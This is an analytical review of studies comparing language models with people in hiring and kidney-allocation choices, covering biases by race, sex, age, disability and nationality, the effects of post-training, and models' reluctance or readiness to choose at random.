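In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested the base and post-trained versions of ten models from ten developers on hiring for jobs that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each model had to choose which of two applicants to interview, and the software allowed it to write only one of the two names, so almost every answer was valid. They ran every comparison equally often with the applicants in each order.

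Qualifications explained an average of 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices, compared with 16.5% after post-training. Race, sex and age together explained 1.5% before post-training and 1.6% after. This suggests that post-training mainly made the models better at judging candidates and barely changed how much group membership mattered overall.

A stronger test would include several worked examples in the prompt, to show the base model what a hiring decision looks like, and give the post-trained version the same text. If the base model then weighted qualifications as heavily as the post-trained version did, any remaining difference in the trait effects would be much easier to attribute to post-training.

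### Whether base models favour White candidates

Gao and colleagues propose that models first learn employers' preference for White applicants from their pretraining text, and that post-training then reverses it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched six post-trained models for biases that the models do not mention when explaining their decisions. All 22 gender biases it found favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured the minority group. It similarly suggests that these could be an overcorrection from safety training. But a post-trained model could equally have such a preference because its base model already had it.

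Wang's base models did lean slightly that way. If they had absorbed a strong bias towards White candidates, random answers might have hidden most of it, but what remained should still have favoured White candidates.

Bone and colleagues' results are more mixed. They signalled race through names, as Gao and colleagues did. Of their ten base models, five significantly favoured Black names, three favoured White names and two showed no significant preference. After post-training, five favoured Black names and none significantly favoured White ones. On average, post-training raised a Black candidate's chance of selection by 1.5 percentage points relative to a White candidate's, and a woman's by 1.1 points relative to a man's.

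These figures are changes in one candidate's chance of selection, which is half the change in the gap between two rivals. On that scale, Wang's shifts are about 1.9 points for Black candidates and 2.5 for women, so the two studies' averages are fairly close. But nearly all of Bone's racial shift came from two models, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. Their base versions were 7.1 and 6.5 points less likely to choose a candidate with a Black name, and post-training moved them to −0.2 and +1.0. Without these two models, the average shift was close to zero.

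The base versions of Gemma and Granite may have been reacting to the rarity of the names rather than judging the applicants, even though the two models look like good examples of the reversal that Gao and colleagues describe. They almost ignored the candidates' qualifications, and the penalty fell mainly on Black women. Each model had to answer by writing a name, and a base model is less likely to write a rare name such as Lakeisha than a common one such as Amy, whatever the question. Repeating the test with "1" and "2" as the answers would help settle whether rarity explains the penalty.

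The rival account may still be right about older models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names despite its post-training, and neither study tested its base version. Newer base models may also have learned some effects of earlier post-training from chatbots' answers on web pages. But for the models that researchers have compared directly, there is little evidence of a general preference for White candidates that post-training reversed.

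The change is more consistent for age, and it hurts older candidates, whom employers also tend to treat badly. Bone and colleagues signalled age through graduation year and compared candidates over 45 with those under 35. Post-training lowered the older candidates' chance of selection by a further 3.6 percentage points on average, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction.

Post-training also made the models agree with one another more, mostly about qualifications. The share of candidates who had less than a 50% chance of being selected by each of at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Applicants rejected by one employer can usually try another, but that helps less if both employers use models with the same preferences.

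### Behaviour that resembles statistical discrimination

Economists distinguish between employers who dislike a group and employers who use group membership to guess how productive someone will be. The second behaviour is called statistical discrimination. An employer who can't see a candidate's ability may rely on beliefs about the group, but less so when the résumé provides better information.

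Wang and colleagues looked for two signs of this. The first is that the same qualification raises some candidates' odds of selection more than others'. In the matched post-trained models, skills one standard deviation higher raised the odds by about 19% for a White man without a disability, and by 32% to 34% for candidates who differed from him in sex, race or disability status. Post-training widened this difference for all three groups.

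The second sign is that the preferences changed when information was missing. Résumés without work experience omitted the whole section, which also listed the candidate's skills. On those résumés, women's advantage fell from about 16% higher odds to 8%, and Black candidates' advantage fell from 12% to 6%. The disability penalty roughly doubled, from 9% lower odds to 16%.

Wang and colleagues assigned the traits at random, so the evidence that the models respond in these ways is causal. The claim that the models do so by estimating productivity is an interpretation. Candidates without work experience also lack the description of skills, so we can't tell from the results which of the two caused the change. Removing the skills but keeping the job titles would separate them. The models also resemble human employers only in part. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés helped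 White applicants more, the opposite of what the models did.

These two patterns also don't explain why disabled candidates are worse off. In the earlier version of the study, Wang and colleagues calculated that, after post-training, the higher reward for qualifications added 0.080 to an average disabled candidate's log odds, while missing information subtracted 0.013. Together, these effects should have favoured disabled candidates, but the measured shift was 0.049 against them. Most of the penalty must therefore be a response to the disability itself.

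### What the post-training data contain

Wang and colleagues also consider whether disabled candidates missed out because post-training data rarely mention disability. They examined Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public collection of about 2.1 million example answers that the Allen Institute for AI used in the first stage of post-training its Olmo 3 models. Disability is scarce in the data and disabled candidates do worse, but this evidence is correlational, and disability differs from race and sex in many other ways. The post-trained models' disability penalty was also larger in occupations where disabled workers are more common, which fits this explanation poorly. To test it, researchers would have to add examples about disabled people, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrank.

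A separate audit of the same data suggests that counting mentions is a poor guide to what a model will write. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that female words such as "she" were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and that most mentions of the 15 occupations they studied referred to men. Yet when they asked Olmo 3 to write stories about workers without stating their sex, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times those of the base model after the first stage of post-training, and 3.1 times after the final stage. The intervals are too wide to be sure that the later stages added anything.

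A model that writes more female characters does not necessarily favor women more in hiring. When Bone and colleagues tested a larger Olmo model after each stage of post-training, its preference for women barely changed, from 2.6 points in the base model to 2.4 after the final stage. The first stage removed a 2-point preference for Black candidates and raised the penalty for older candidates from 5 points to 10. The shift on race was in the opposite direction to Wang's average.

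Liu and colleagues provide causal evidence that the mix of post-training data can create a preference, but they studied political and social opinions, not hiring. They built 11 versions of a training set from survey questions on which two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered in training, when most of the examples gave one group's answer, the trained model gave that answer even more often than the examples did. This gap was smaller when the models reasoned before answering. Results on standard tests of social bias did not consistently follow the opinion mix, so the finding may not carry over to decisions about job applicants.

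In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used models with a known political or religious leaning to answer ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the leaning, although the training data contained no opinion questions. If developers train one model on another's answers, a preference about disabled candidates could spread in the same way without the word "disabled" appearing anywhere in the data, so counting mentions of the word could miss the source of the preference.

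### Shifts inside the models

A language model converts the text it reads into lists of numbers, called internal representations, and calculates its answer from them. Wang and colleagues propose that post-training shifts how models represent the groups, which contributes to the change in the models' choices. Seeing both changes after post-training is correlational evidence, because post-training alters a model's representations in many ways at once, and most of these alterations may have nothing to do with hiring.

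Researchers can test for a causal link by changing a model's internal representations while it reads and checking whether its answer changes. Liu and colleagues did this with their survey questions by adding the difference between the representations of two groups' typical answers. Depending on how they had trained the model, this switched between 3% and 37% of the answers on which it had agreed with its preferred group. To apply the test to hiring, researchers would move a post-trained model's representation of disability back to where it was in the base model, and see whether the penalty for disability fell while the weight it gave qualifications stayed the same.

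## Recruiters and models choosing between the same applicants

The hiring studies discussed so far compared models with employers who had judged other applicants, often many years earlier. Few studies have models and people judge the same applicants. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) puts a model in the recruiter's role, using a type of experiment that labour economists run on people, but leaves the comparison with human recruiters to future work. Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) made that comparison in Ecuador in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*.

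The researchers hired 277 recruiters in Quito, who believed they were filling real vacancies. Each recruiter chose between two applicants for each of ten jobs, from warehouse assistant to software developer. The two were about the same age and had similar education and experience. Three of the ten pairs matched a man with a woman, three an Ecuadorian with a Venezuelan, and three a straight applicant with a gay or lesbian one. The tenth pair had no such difference. Between 17 and 40 recruiters judged each of the 100 possible pairs.

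The researchers then had GPT-4o mini choose between the same applicants. They created four groups of 277 agents, and each agent judged the same ten pairs that one of the recruiters had judged.

| Group | What guided the choice | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Task instructions, the job and both applicants | +1.77 | 0.76 |
| Avatars | The same, plus one recruiter's background, personality and test scores to imitate | +1.53 | 0.72 |
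| Clones | The same as Avatars, but limited to the information that recruiter had opened, in the same order of jobs | +0.80 | 0.99 |
| Human recruiters | | 0 | 1.00 |
| Randomistas | A coin toss | −0.30 | 0.98 |

### What the score measures

The score comes from a method for marking exams. Each pair of applicants is a question, and the answer key is whichever applicant most of the Robots chose. The probability that a recruiter agrees with the key is

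P(agree) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*s* − *b*))),

where *s* is the recruiter's score, *b* is the score at which agreement is as likely as not, and *a* is how steeply agreement rises with the score. The researchers set the average recruiter at 0 and used the standard deviation among recruiters as the unit.

The score therefore measures how consistently someone sides with the machine's usual choice, not whether they prefer or reject women, migrants or gay applicants. Abril and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o mini chose the applicant from each group, so their results can't show whether the model amplified, reduced or reversed the recruiters' biases.

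A recruiter can be consistent and still get a low score. If the Robots favour education and a recruiter always favours experience, the recruiter will disagree with the key whenever the two criteria point to different applicants, and may score no better than someone tossing a coin. The Robots have an advantage because the key is their own majority choice.

The scores are also very noisy, because each is based on only ten choices. All the Randomistas chose in the same way, so the differences between their scores are due only to luck. Their scores vary almost as much as the recruiters' do (0.98 against 1.00), so most of the variation among recruiters could be luck too. This would explain why 16 facts about the recruiters, such as age, personality and education, together with their sector of experience, accounted for only 9% of the variation. Sixteen irrelevant facts would account for about 6%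 by chance.

Abril and colleagues also found that a mixture of 89% Randomistas and 11% Robots best reproduces the spread of human scores. A population in which everybody leaned slightly towards the machine's choice could produce a similar spread, so the result doesn't mean that recruiters chose at random 89% of the time. The recruiters agreed with the key more often than the Randomistas did, by a margin too large to be chance.

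### How the recruiters treated minorities

Three earlier papers on the same experiment report the recruiters' biases. Their samples range from 391 to 394 recruiters because they also include people who did not finish every step.

The largest gap is by nationality. Zanoni and Fabregas (2024) report in *The Migrant Penalty in Latin America* that recruiters chose the Ecuadorian 59% of the time and the Venezuelan 41%, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap was 26 points in jobs that need local knowledge or contact with the public, and 10 points in the others. The Venezuelans' profiles listed some education or work in Venezuela, so part of the gap may reflect doubts about foreign experience. Recruiters also proposed salaries 2% to 3% lower for Venezuelans.

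In *Exploring Gender Discrimination*, Zanoni, Duryea and Paredes (2024) report that women had an advantage of about 5 points over men. Recruiters preferred women for cleaning and call-centre work and men for maintenance. The paper attributes the overall preference for women mainly to male recruiters, who favoured women by 10 points, compared with 3 for female recruiters. But the sample included so few male recruiters that the difference between the two groups could be chance.

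The average gap for sexual orientation was close to zero because two opposite biases cancelled out. Zanoni, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Labor Market Discrimination against LGTBQ+ in the Case of Ecuador*, found that recruiters chose lesbians over straight women by 57.5% to 42.5%, but chose gay men less often than straight men.

These recruiters looked almost random on the agreement score but were clearly biased. The table uses four simple ways of choosing between an Ecuadorian and a Venezuelan applicant to show how both can be true.

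| Way of choosing | Same choice if asked again | Gap in favour of Ecuadorians |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 0 |
| Toss a coin loaded 59 to 41 | 52% | 18 points |
| Always take the more experienced applicant | 100% | 0, if both groups are equally experienced |
| Always take the Ecuadorian | 100% | 100 points |

An 18-point bias raises consistency by only two points, so a measure of consistency would almost certainly not detect it. The third rule is perfectly consistent and has no gap.

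### Whether random choice is fair

Abril and colleagues suggest that the recruiters' inconsistency may be a form of fairness. They argue that a fair rule gives two equally good applicants the same chance, as a coin toss does. A model that always prefers one kind of applicant gives the other kind no chance.

The argument has some force, especially when many employers use the same model and so turn down the same people. (The same concern arises when one model decides who gets a donor kidney.)

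But the recruiters passed over Venezuelans 59% of the time, so the applicants did not have equal chances. The applicants were also not quite equally qualified, since in 34 of the 100 pairs their experience differed by three months or more. A model that always picked the slightly more experienced applicant would look rigid on this test, but many employers would consider its choices reasonable.

Inconsistency can also come from carelessness, which is harder to defend. A recruiter who barely reads the applications will choose at random not only between equal applicants but also between a strong applicant and a weak one. The evidence on how carefully these recruiters worked is mixed. They spent an average of 82 minutes on the task, opened the work-experience page for about 95% of the applicants in the nationality pairs, and proposed higher salaries for people with more education and experience.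 But they received a flat fee for finishing, whatever the quality of their choices, and recruiters who joined through a colleague's referral were less likely to open the personal-information page than those who answered an advertisement.

The Clones' results suggest that unread information mattered. Hiding whatever the human recruiter had not opened lowered the average score from 1.53 to 0.80, about 40% of the gap between the Robots and the recruiters. The order of the jobs can't explain the drop, because the agents kept no memory between decisions. However, the hidden pages sometimes included the applicant's nationality or sexual orientation, so the Clones may have chosen differently because they couldn't see those details rather than because they knew less about the applicants' qualifications.

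Two additions to the experiment would show whether the recruiters were inconsistent because they were careless or because they were fair-minded. No recruiter judged the same pair twice, so repeating some pairs would measure how often recruiters change their choice between the same two applicants. Adding pairs in which one applicant is clearly stronger would show whether recruiters notice the difference. If they reliably chose the stronger applicant and varied only when the two were close, their inconsistency would be much easier to defend.

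### Gender gaps in two working recruitment systems

Two field studies from 2026 report gender gaps in selection by both people and AI. Neither study used a chatbot. Both used real applicants rather than the matched pairs used in name-based audits, so the men and women may have differed in ways that mattered for the job. The table gives women's chance of selection divided by men's, so a figure below 1 means women were less likely to be selected.

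| | Interviews for US technology jobs | Danish job portal |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Language model that analyses transcripts, with a scoring model trained on experts' ratings | Recommendation algorithm that matches CVs to job advertisements |
| Selection | Top 25% of scores | Contacted about a job |
| People alone | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| AI alone | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| People and AI together | Not tested | 0.85 |

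The human figures are almost the same, but the AI inverted the gap in one study and amplified it in the other.

For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators. The main comparison covers 1,019 applicants who recorded answers to five questions. Four professional evaluators and a commercial AI tool scored every interview on the same criteria. The tool uses RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that analyses text but does not hold conversations. Its scoring model learned from more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts.

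Men made up 59% of these applicants, 63% of the evaluators' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Based on calculations from the published figures, the evaluators shortlisted about 27% of the men and 23% of the women, a 4-point gap that could be due to chance. The AI shortlisted about 19% of the men and 30% of the women, a 10-point gap in favor of women. Avery and colleagues report a larger difference between the evaluators and the AI for the top 10%, but so many applicants tied on the evaluators' scores that the evaluators' "top 10%" is the same list as their top 25%.

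The AI read only transcripts, while the evaluators watched or heard the applicants. The evaluators' preference for men, if it is real, could therefore come from voices or appearance rather than from how they judged the answers. Giving some evaluators only the transcripts would test this.

The evaluators were less consistent than the AI. When all four rated the same 100 applicants, the correlation between their scores was 0.66. Their scores also tended to rise as the day went on. The interviews came in random order, so this drift should have affected men and women alike. It adds noise but can't easily explain a gender gap. The AI's scores didn't drift, but its gender gap was larger.

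Avery and colleagues argue that the AI was the better judge because its scores better predicted who had a new job or role a year later. Applicants whom the AI scored one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 4 points for the evaluators' scores. When both scores were included in the same analysis, the AI's advantage was significant only at the 10% level. Getting a job is also an imperfect test of ability. Most Fortune 100 companies use the interview platform, so the AI's scores may predict who gets hired partly because other employers rely on the same tool.

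These results also don't show which gender gap was more accurate. The scores predicted new jobs about equally well for men and women, but this could be true even if the tool rated every woman slightly too high. A better check would be to compare how successful men and women with the same score were afterwards.

The recorded interviews themselves discouraged applicants, especially women. Of the people invited to record one, 40% did so, compared with 68% for a live online interview, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. Telling applicants that an AI would do the scoring made no significant difference. An employer who adopted the whole system would therefore shortlist more women, but from a pool with fewer women in it.

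Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm trained on candidates' replies to earlier approaches by recruiters compared the advertisement with the CVs in the database and listed 100 candidates. The recruiter could ignore this list or check it before searching the database.

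Recruiters who ignored the algorithm's list contacted women at 81% of the rate for men. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the same number of people from the top of those lists, the figure would have been 70%. When recruiters checked the list and then searched for themselves, it was 85%.

The recruiters could not see names, photos or gender, so they were not reacting to those directly. The rates compare all the women in the database with all the men, regardless of occupation, so even unbiased recruiters would contact women less often if more of the vacancies were in trades where few women work. But the gap persisted within many fields. Among candidates classified as electricians, for example, women's rate was 59% of men's.

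Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the algorithm together produce the fairest result, and suggest that looking at the recommendations improves the search that follows. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the job, so the vacancies where they used them may have differed from the others from the start.

The algorithm's own lists suggest that the vacancies in the two groups differed. It produced each list before the recruiter decided whether to look, so its ratio should have been the same in both groups if the vacancies were alike. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, and the published averages imply about 0.68 for the rest. Recruiters with the list outperformed those without it by 0.04, and this difference of 0.03 would account for most of that. The apparent benefit of combining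 recruiters with the algorithm may therefore come largely from the kinds of jobs involved.

The evidence that recruiters corrected the algorithm is stronger, because it comes from the same vacancies. In vacancies where recruiters checked the list, contacting only its top picks would have given a ratio of 0.71, while the people they contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Jobindex could test whether the list also improves recruiters' own searches by showing it for only a random half of vacancies.

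## Who should receive a donor kidney

About 98,000 people in the US are waiting for a kidney, but only about 20,000 kidneys become available each year (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024, *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*). Patients who are passed over may die. National rules rank patients mainly by medical facts, such as age and antigen levels, and by practical ones, such as time on the waiting list. Many people would also consider how a patient has lived and who depends on them.

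Two studies gave language models the same choices between patients that members of the public had faced. The cases are hypothetical and leave out most of what a transplant team would consider, so the studies compare values rather than medical skill.

### How people choose between two patients

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 100 people which traits a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age came up most often (80 for, 10 against), but the question had mentioned it as an example. Habits that affect health came next (53 for, 5 against), then general health (44 for, 9 against). Only 18 people proposed counting dependents.

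Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients and chose who should get a kidney in each pair. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The published results imply that people chose the younger patient in 84% of the pairs that differed in age, the lighter drinker in 78% of those that differed in drinking, and the patient without cancer in 66% of those that differed in health.

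Some people would rather not choose. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 60 people had to pick one of two patients, while another 62 could also flip a coin. The second group flipped in 275 of 930 answers (30%). If people flipped only when the two patients seemed equal, splitting the flips evenly between the patients should reproduce the forced choices. That would give the less popular patient 23% of the kidneys, but people who had to choose gave that patient only 17%. Some of those who flipped probably leaned towards the more popular patient but didn't want a slight preference to decide who lived.

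McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to.

### Fourteen pairs, judged 60 times by each model

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 14 pairs of patients from the coin-flip survey to nine models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1. In nine pairs, the patients differed only in age, drinking or number of dependent children, while in the other five they differed in several of these at once. Each model judged all 14 pairs 60 times.

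The models generally shared the human majority's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published answers are an exception, favouring a 55-year-old over an otherwise identical 32-year-old. But the model clearly preferred younger patients in another test, so the published answers may be listed in the wrong order.

People chose against the majority in 17.3% of answers. The models' figures range from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nearly all of these match how often each model departed from its own usual answer, so they measure consistency, although Dickerson and colleagues present all the figures as choices against the majority. A model could score close to zero and still disagree with most people on every pair. Its consistency can also look like a stronger preference than people have.

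Dickerson and colleagues report that people preferred the patient with more dependents and that the models diverged from them on this. But their detailed results show that six of the nine models also chose that patient in at least 95% of runs when nothing else differed. Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependents.

Claude's preference for patients with fewer dependents may mostly reflect the order in which the patients were listed. In all three pairs that tested dependents alone, the patient with fewer was listed first. When the researchers reversed the order, Claude changed its choice in five of the 14 pairs, and in all five the patients differed in dependents. Claude may have favoured the first patient when it had no strong reason to prefer either, much as the models in Rozado's hiring test favoured the first CV.

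The models disagreed with one another more when they had to weigh dependents against another trait. Given an 18-year-old without children and a 32-year-old with two, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 always chose the 18-year-old. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent 97% of the time.

### How much age, drinking and health counted

Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models the 28 pairs from Freedman's survey, 30 times each. They published how often each of the eight patients won, and these win rates can be converted into gaps. Every patient appears in seven pairs, and 16 of the 28 pairs differ in any one trait, so

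gap = 7 × (*F* − *U*) / 16,

where *F* is the sum of the win rates of the four patients with the favoured version of the trait and *U* is the sum for the other four. A gap of 68 points for age means that the younger patient won 84% of the pairs that differed in age and the older patient 16%. The models' figures could be off by a point or two because of rounding.

| | Younger over older | Light over heavy drinker | Healthy over cancer in remission |
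|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94 | 55 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93 | 52 | 31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77 | 70 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 71 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70 | 73 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64 | 74 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 91 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 79 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45 | 85 | 38 |

No model reversed any of the three preferences people showed. Seven of the nine favored light drinkers more strongly than people did, while the two DeepSeek models matched people. The DeepSeek models chose the younger patient almost regardless of anything else, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave age less weight than people did. Given a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who rarely drank, DeepSeek's models would usually give the kidney to the 30-year-old, and Llama would usually give it to the 70-year-old.

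These priorities depended partly on whether the model could see its earlier choices. In the main test it could, just as human participants could remember theirs. When the researchers asked about each pair of patients in a new conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put age first instead of drinking. When a young heavy drinker competed with an older light drinker, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient was labelled A. A hospital that asked about each pair in a new conversation could therefore get a different ranking from the one in the table.

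The models also departed from people on harder cases. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people to judge kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, repeating some to see whether their answers changed. Dickerson and colleagues gave models cases from that study. When one patient was better on every trait, typically over 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In several cases that divided people, most models preferred the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list. They also tended to reject a patient with a record of serious crimes, even when that patient had children or drank less.

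### Models that rarely flipped a coin

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the 14 pairs with "Flip a coin" as a third option. Most models almost never chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did.

The wording of the coin-flip option might have affected the models' answers, so the researchers replaced it with other ways of not choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". This made some difference for Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely declined to choose. Raising the temperature to its maximum made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flip a coin almost every time, but much of their output was then gibberish, so this doesn't show that they had become more hesitant.

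When one patient has three drinks a week and the other has four, a model that always picks the lighter drinker makes the same choice as people who had to pick one. But most people wanted to give both patients an equal chance, so the model's choices misrepresent their preference.

### What training on human choices repaired

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether training could bring models closer to people, using 132 people's answers to 40 pairs each. They trained four open models on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. They did this once with forced choices and once with answers from people who could flip a coin. The table compares how often the models and a decision tree, a simple statistical model trained on the same answers, predicted people's answers.

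| | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin allowed, before | Coin allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | | 78% | | 64% |

Before training, these models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did. After training, they did so about as often as people, and their choices involving dependents also became more like people's. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because the models weren't told whose answer they were predicting, and a single prediction can't match two people who disagree about the same patients.

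Training was much less successful with indecision, as the models learned that people sometimes flip a coin but learned little about when. They had never flipped a coin before training and often did so afterwards, but more than 60% of their flips were on cases where the person had made a choice. If people flipped in 30% of cases, as they did in the earlier survey, random flips would land on such cases 70% of the time. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

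Showing a model one person's past choices didn't work well either. Dickerson and colleagues put 20 of a person's decisions in the prompt and asked eight larger models to predict the other 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on forced choices rose from 58% to 64%, but GPT-4o's fell from 61% to 57%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82%, so the examples contained enough information to predict most of that person's other choices.

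### Patients whose habits may have made them ill

Drinking could count against a patient either because it makes the transplant less likely to succeed or because people blame the patient for being ill. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models on Chan and colleagues' vignettes about blame. Seven of the models ran both with and without reasoning before the answer, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of a vignette ten times.

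In one set of vignettes, two patients need a kidney and are identical except that Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly. The doctors give the kidney to Patient A because of B's habit. Chan's 188 participants and the models rated how responsible B was for the habit, for the kidney failure and for not getting the kidney.

In a second set, 445 people chose whether the kidney should go to A, to B or to one of them at random. This time, B gave up the habit after the diagnosis, is unlikely to relapse and has the same life expectancy as A, who never had the habit.

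| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Responsible for not getting the kidney (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |
| Gave the kidney to Patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

The models' average for the habit was 4.43, almost exactly the human figure. Both people and models rated B less responsible for losing the kidney when B had given up the habit, by 0.79 points for people and 0.89 for models.

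But the models rarely acted on these judgements. Most of them nearly always chose at random, while people gave the kidney to B only 3.2% of the time, 64 percentage points less often than to A. The models also objected more strongly than people to using the habit as a reason, rating the unfairness of such a decision at 5.6 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. They mostly disagreed that losing the kidney would be B's own fault (2.9, compared with 4.8 for people).

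Two models were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never chose at random, so it favored A more strongly than people did. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B in about 20% of answers.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested smoking vignettes about lung cancer and hip replacement, for which they had no comparable human answers. Most models again chose at random. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose at random every time in the kidney and lung cases but gave the hip operation to the non-smoker in 85% of answers. It may have treated smoking as a medical risk in the hip case, where smoking makes infection after surgery more likely but doesn't cause the disease.

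### Whether the patient could have known

The second set of vignettes also varied what the patients knew. Some knew that the habit could damage their kidneys, some didn't know but could easily have found out, and some had no easy way to find out.

The models largely excused B for not knowing the risk. Their rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 out of 7 when B knew the risk to 2.1 when B couldn't easily have known it, while the human rating fell only from 5.4 to 5.0. In the second case, the models without reasoning were also about two thirds less likely to give the kidney to A. The paper gives two different sets of figures for this drop, but both give the same proportion.

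About 71% of people gave the kidney to A when B knew the risk, 70% when B could easily have found out and 62% when B could not. Chan and colleagues found that access to knowledge had a statistically significant effect on these choices, so Hosseini and colleagues go too far in concluding that people don't take it into account. People also thought B significantly more at fault for losing the kidney when B had known the risk. These effects are much smaller in people than in the models.

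In other versions, a person or an AI had wrongly told the patients that the habit was safe. The models treated these patients much like those who had no access to the facts, and the source of the bad advice made little difference.

### Why the models flipped so few coins in one study and so many in the other

People left the decision to chance in 30% of answers in the coin-flip survey and 29% in Chan's. The models hardly ever left it to chance in Dickerson's study, but did in most of their answers in Hosseini's.

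The wording of the option doesn't explain this. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the second set of vignettes with five of their models. The models chose the third option in 79% of answers when it was worded "decide randomly", 78% for "leave it to chance", 74% for "flip a coin" and still 59% for "decline to choose". In Dickerson's study, none of the alternative wordings made indecision common.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients. Dickerson's pairs differ in traits such as age that a model can treat as good reasons, while theirs differ only in B's past behaviour. This is probably right, but three of Dickerson's pairs also differed only in drinking, and nearly all the models still chose the lighter drinker. Those cases didn't specify whether the drinking affected the patient's prospects, so a model could assume that the lighter drinker would do better. Hosseini's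 vignettes rule this out by giving both patients the same chance of recovery and life expectancy. That leaves blame as the only reason to prefer A, and most of the models didn't use it.

Two other differences may have contributed. Only Llama 3.3 was in both studies, and newer models may be more willing to leave a decision to chance. Hosseini's prompts also asked about fairness alongside the choice, and the models had already seen similar cases in the same conversation. When the researchers asked each question separately, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. That is still far more than in Dickerson's study, so the surrounding questions explain only part of the difference. Researchers could test directly whether stating that both patients have the same prospects matters by giving the same models Dickerson's drinking pairs with and without that statement.

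### Whether post-training taught the models to randomise

Hosseini and colleagues accept that training on human ratings, which penalises answers that look discriminatory, probably encourages models to choose at random. But they argue that this can't fully explain the pattern, and that the models have a stable commitment to fair procedure. They point out that the models do more than avoid the question, since their answers describe a decision based on B's habit as unfair. The preference also persists when models reason before answering. The seven models tested both ways chose at random in 82% of answers without reasoning and 88% with it.

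The researchers also read the reasoning in 450 answers from five models. In 279 of these, the model rated B as highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of those 279, it acknowledged B's responsibility and then gave fairness as a reason to set it aside.

This is good evidence that the models didn't overlook B's responsibility, but weak evidence of where the preference came from. Post-training can teach a model to choose at random, to call the alternative unfair and to explain both in terms of equal treatment, so a stable, well-argued preference can still be a product of training. Developers also train models to reason, so a preference that persists under reasoning is still influenced by post-training. Most of the increase with reasoning came from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

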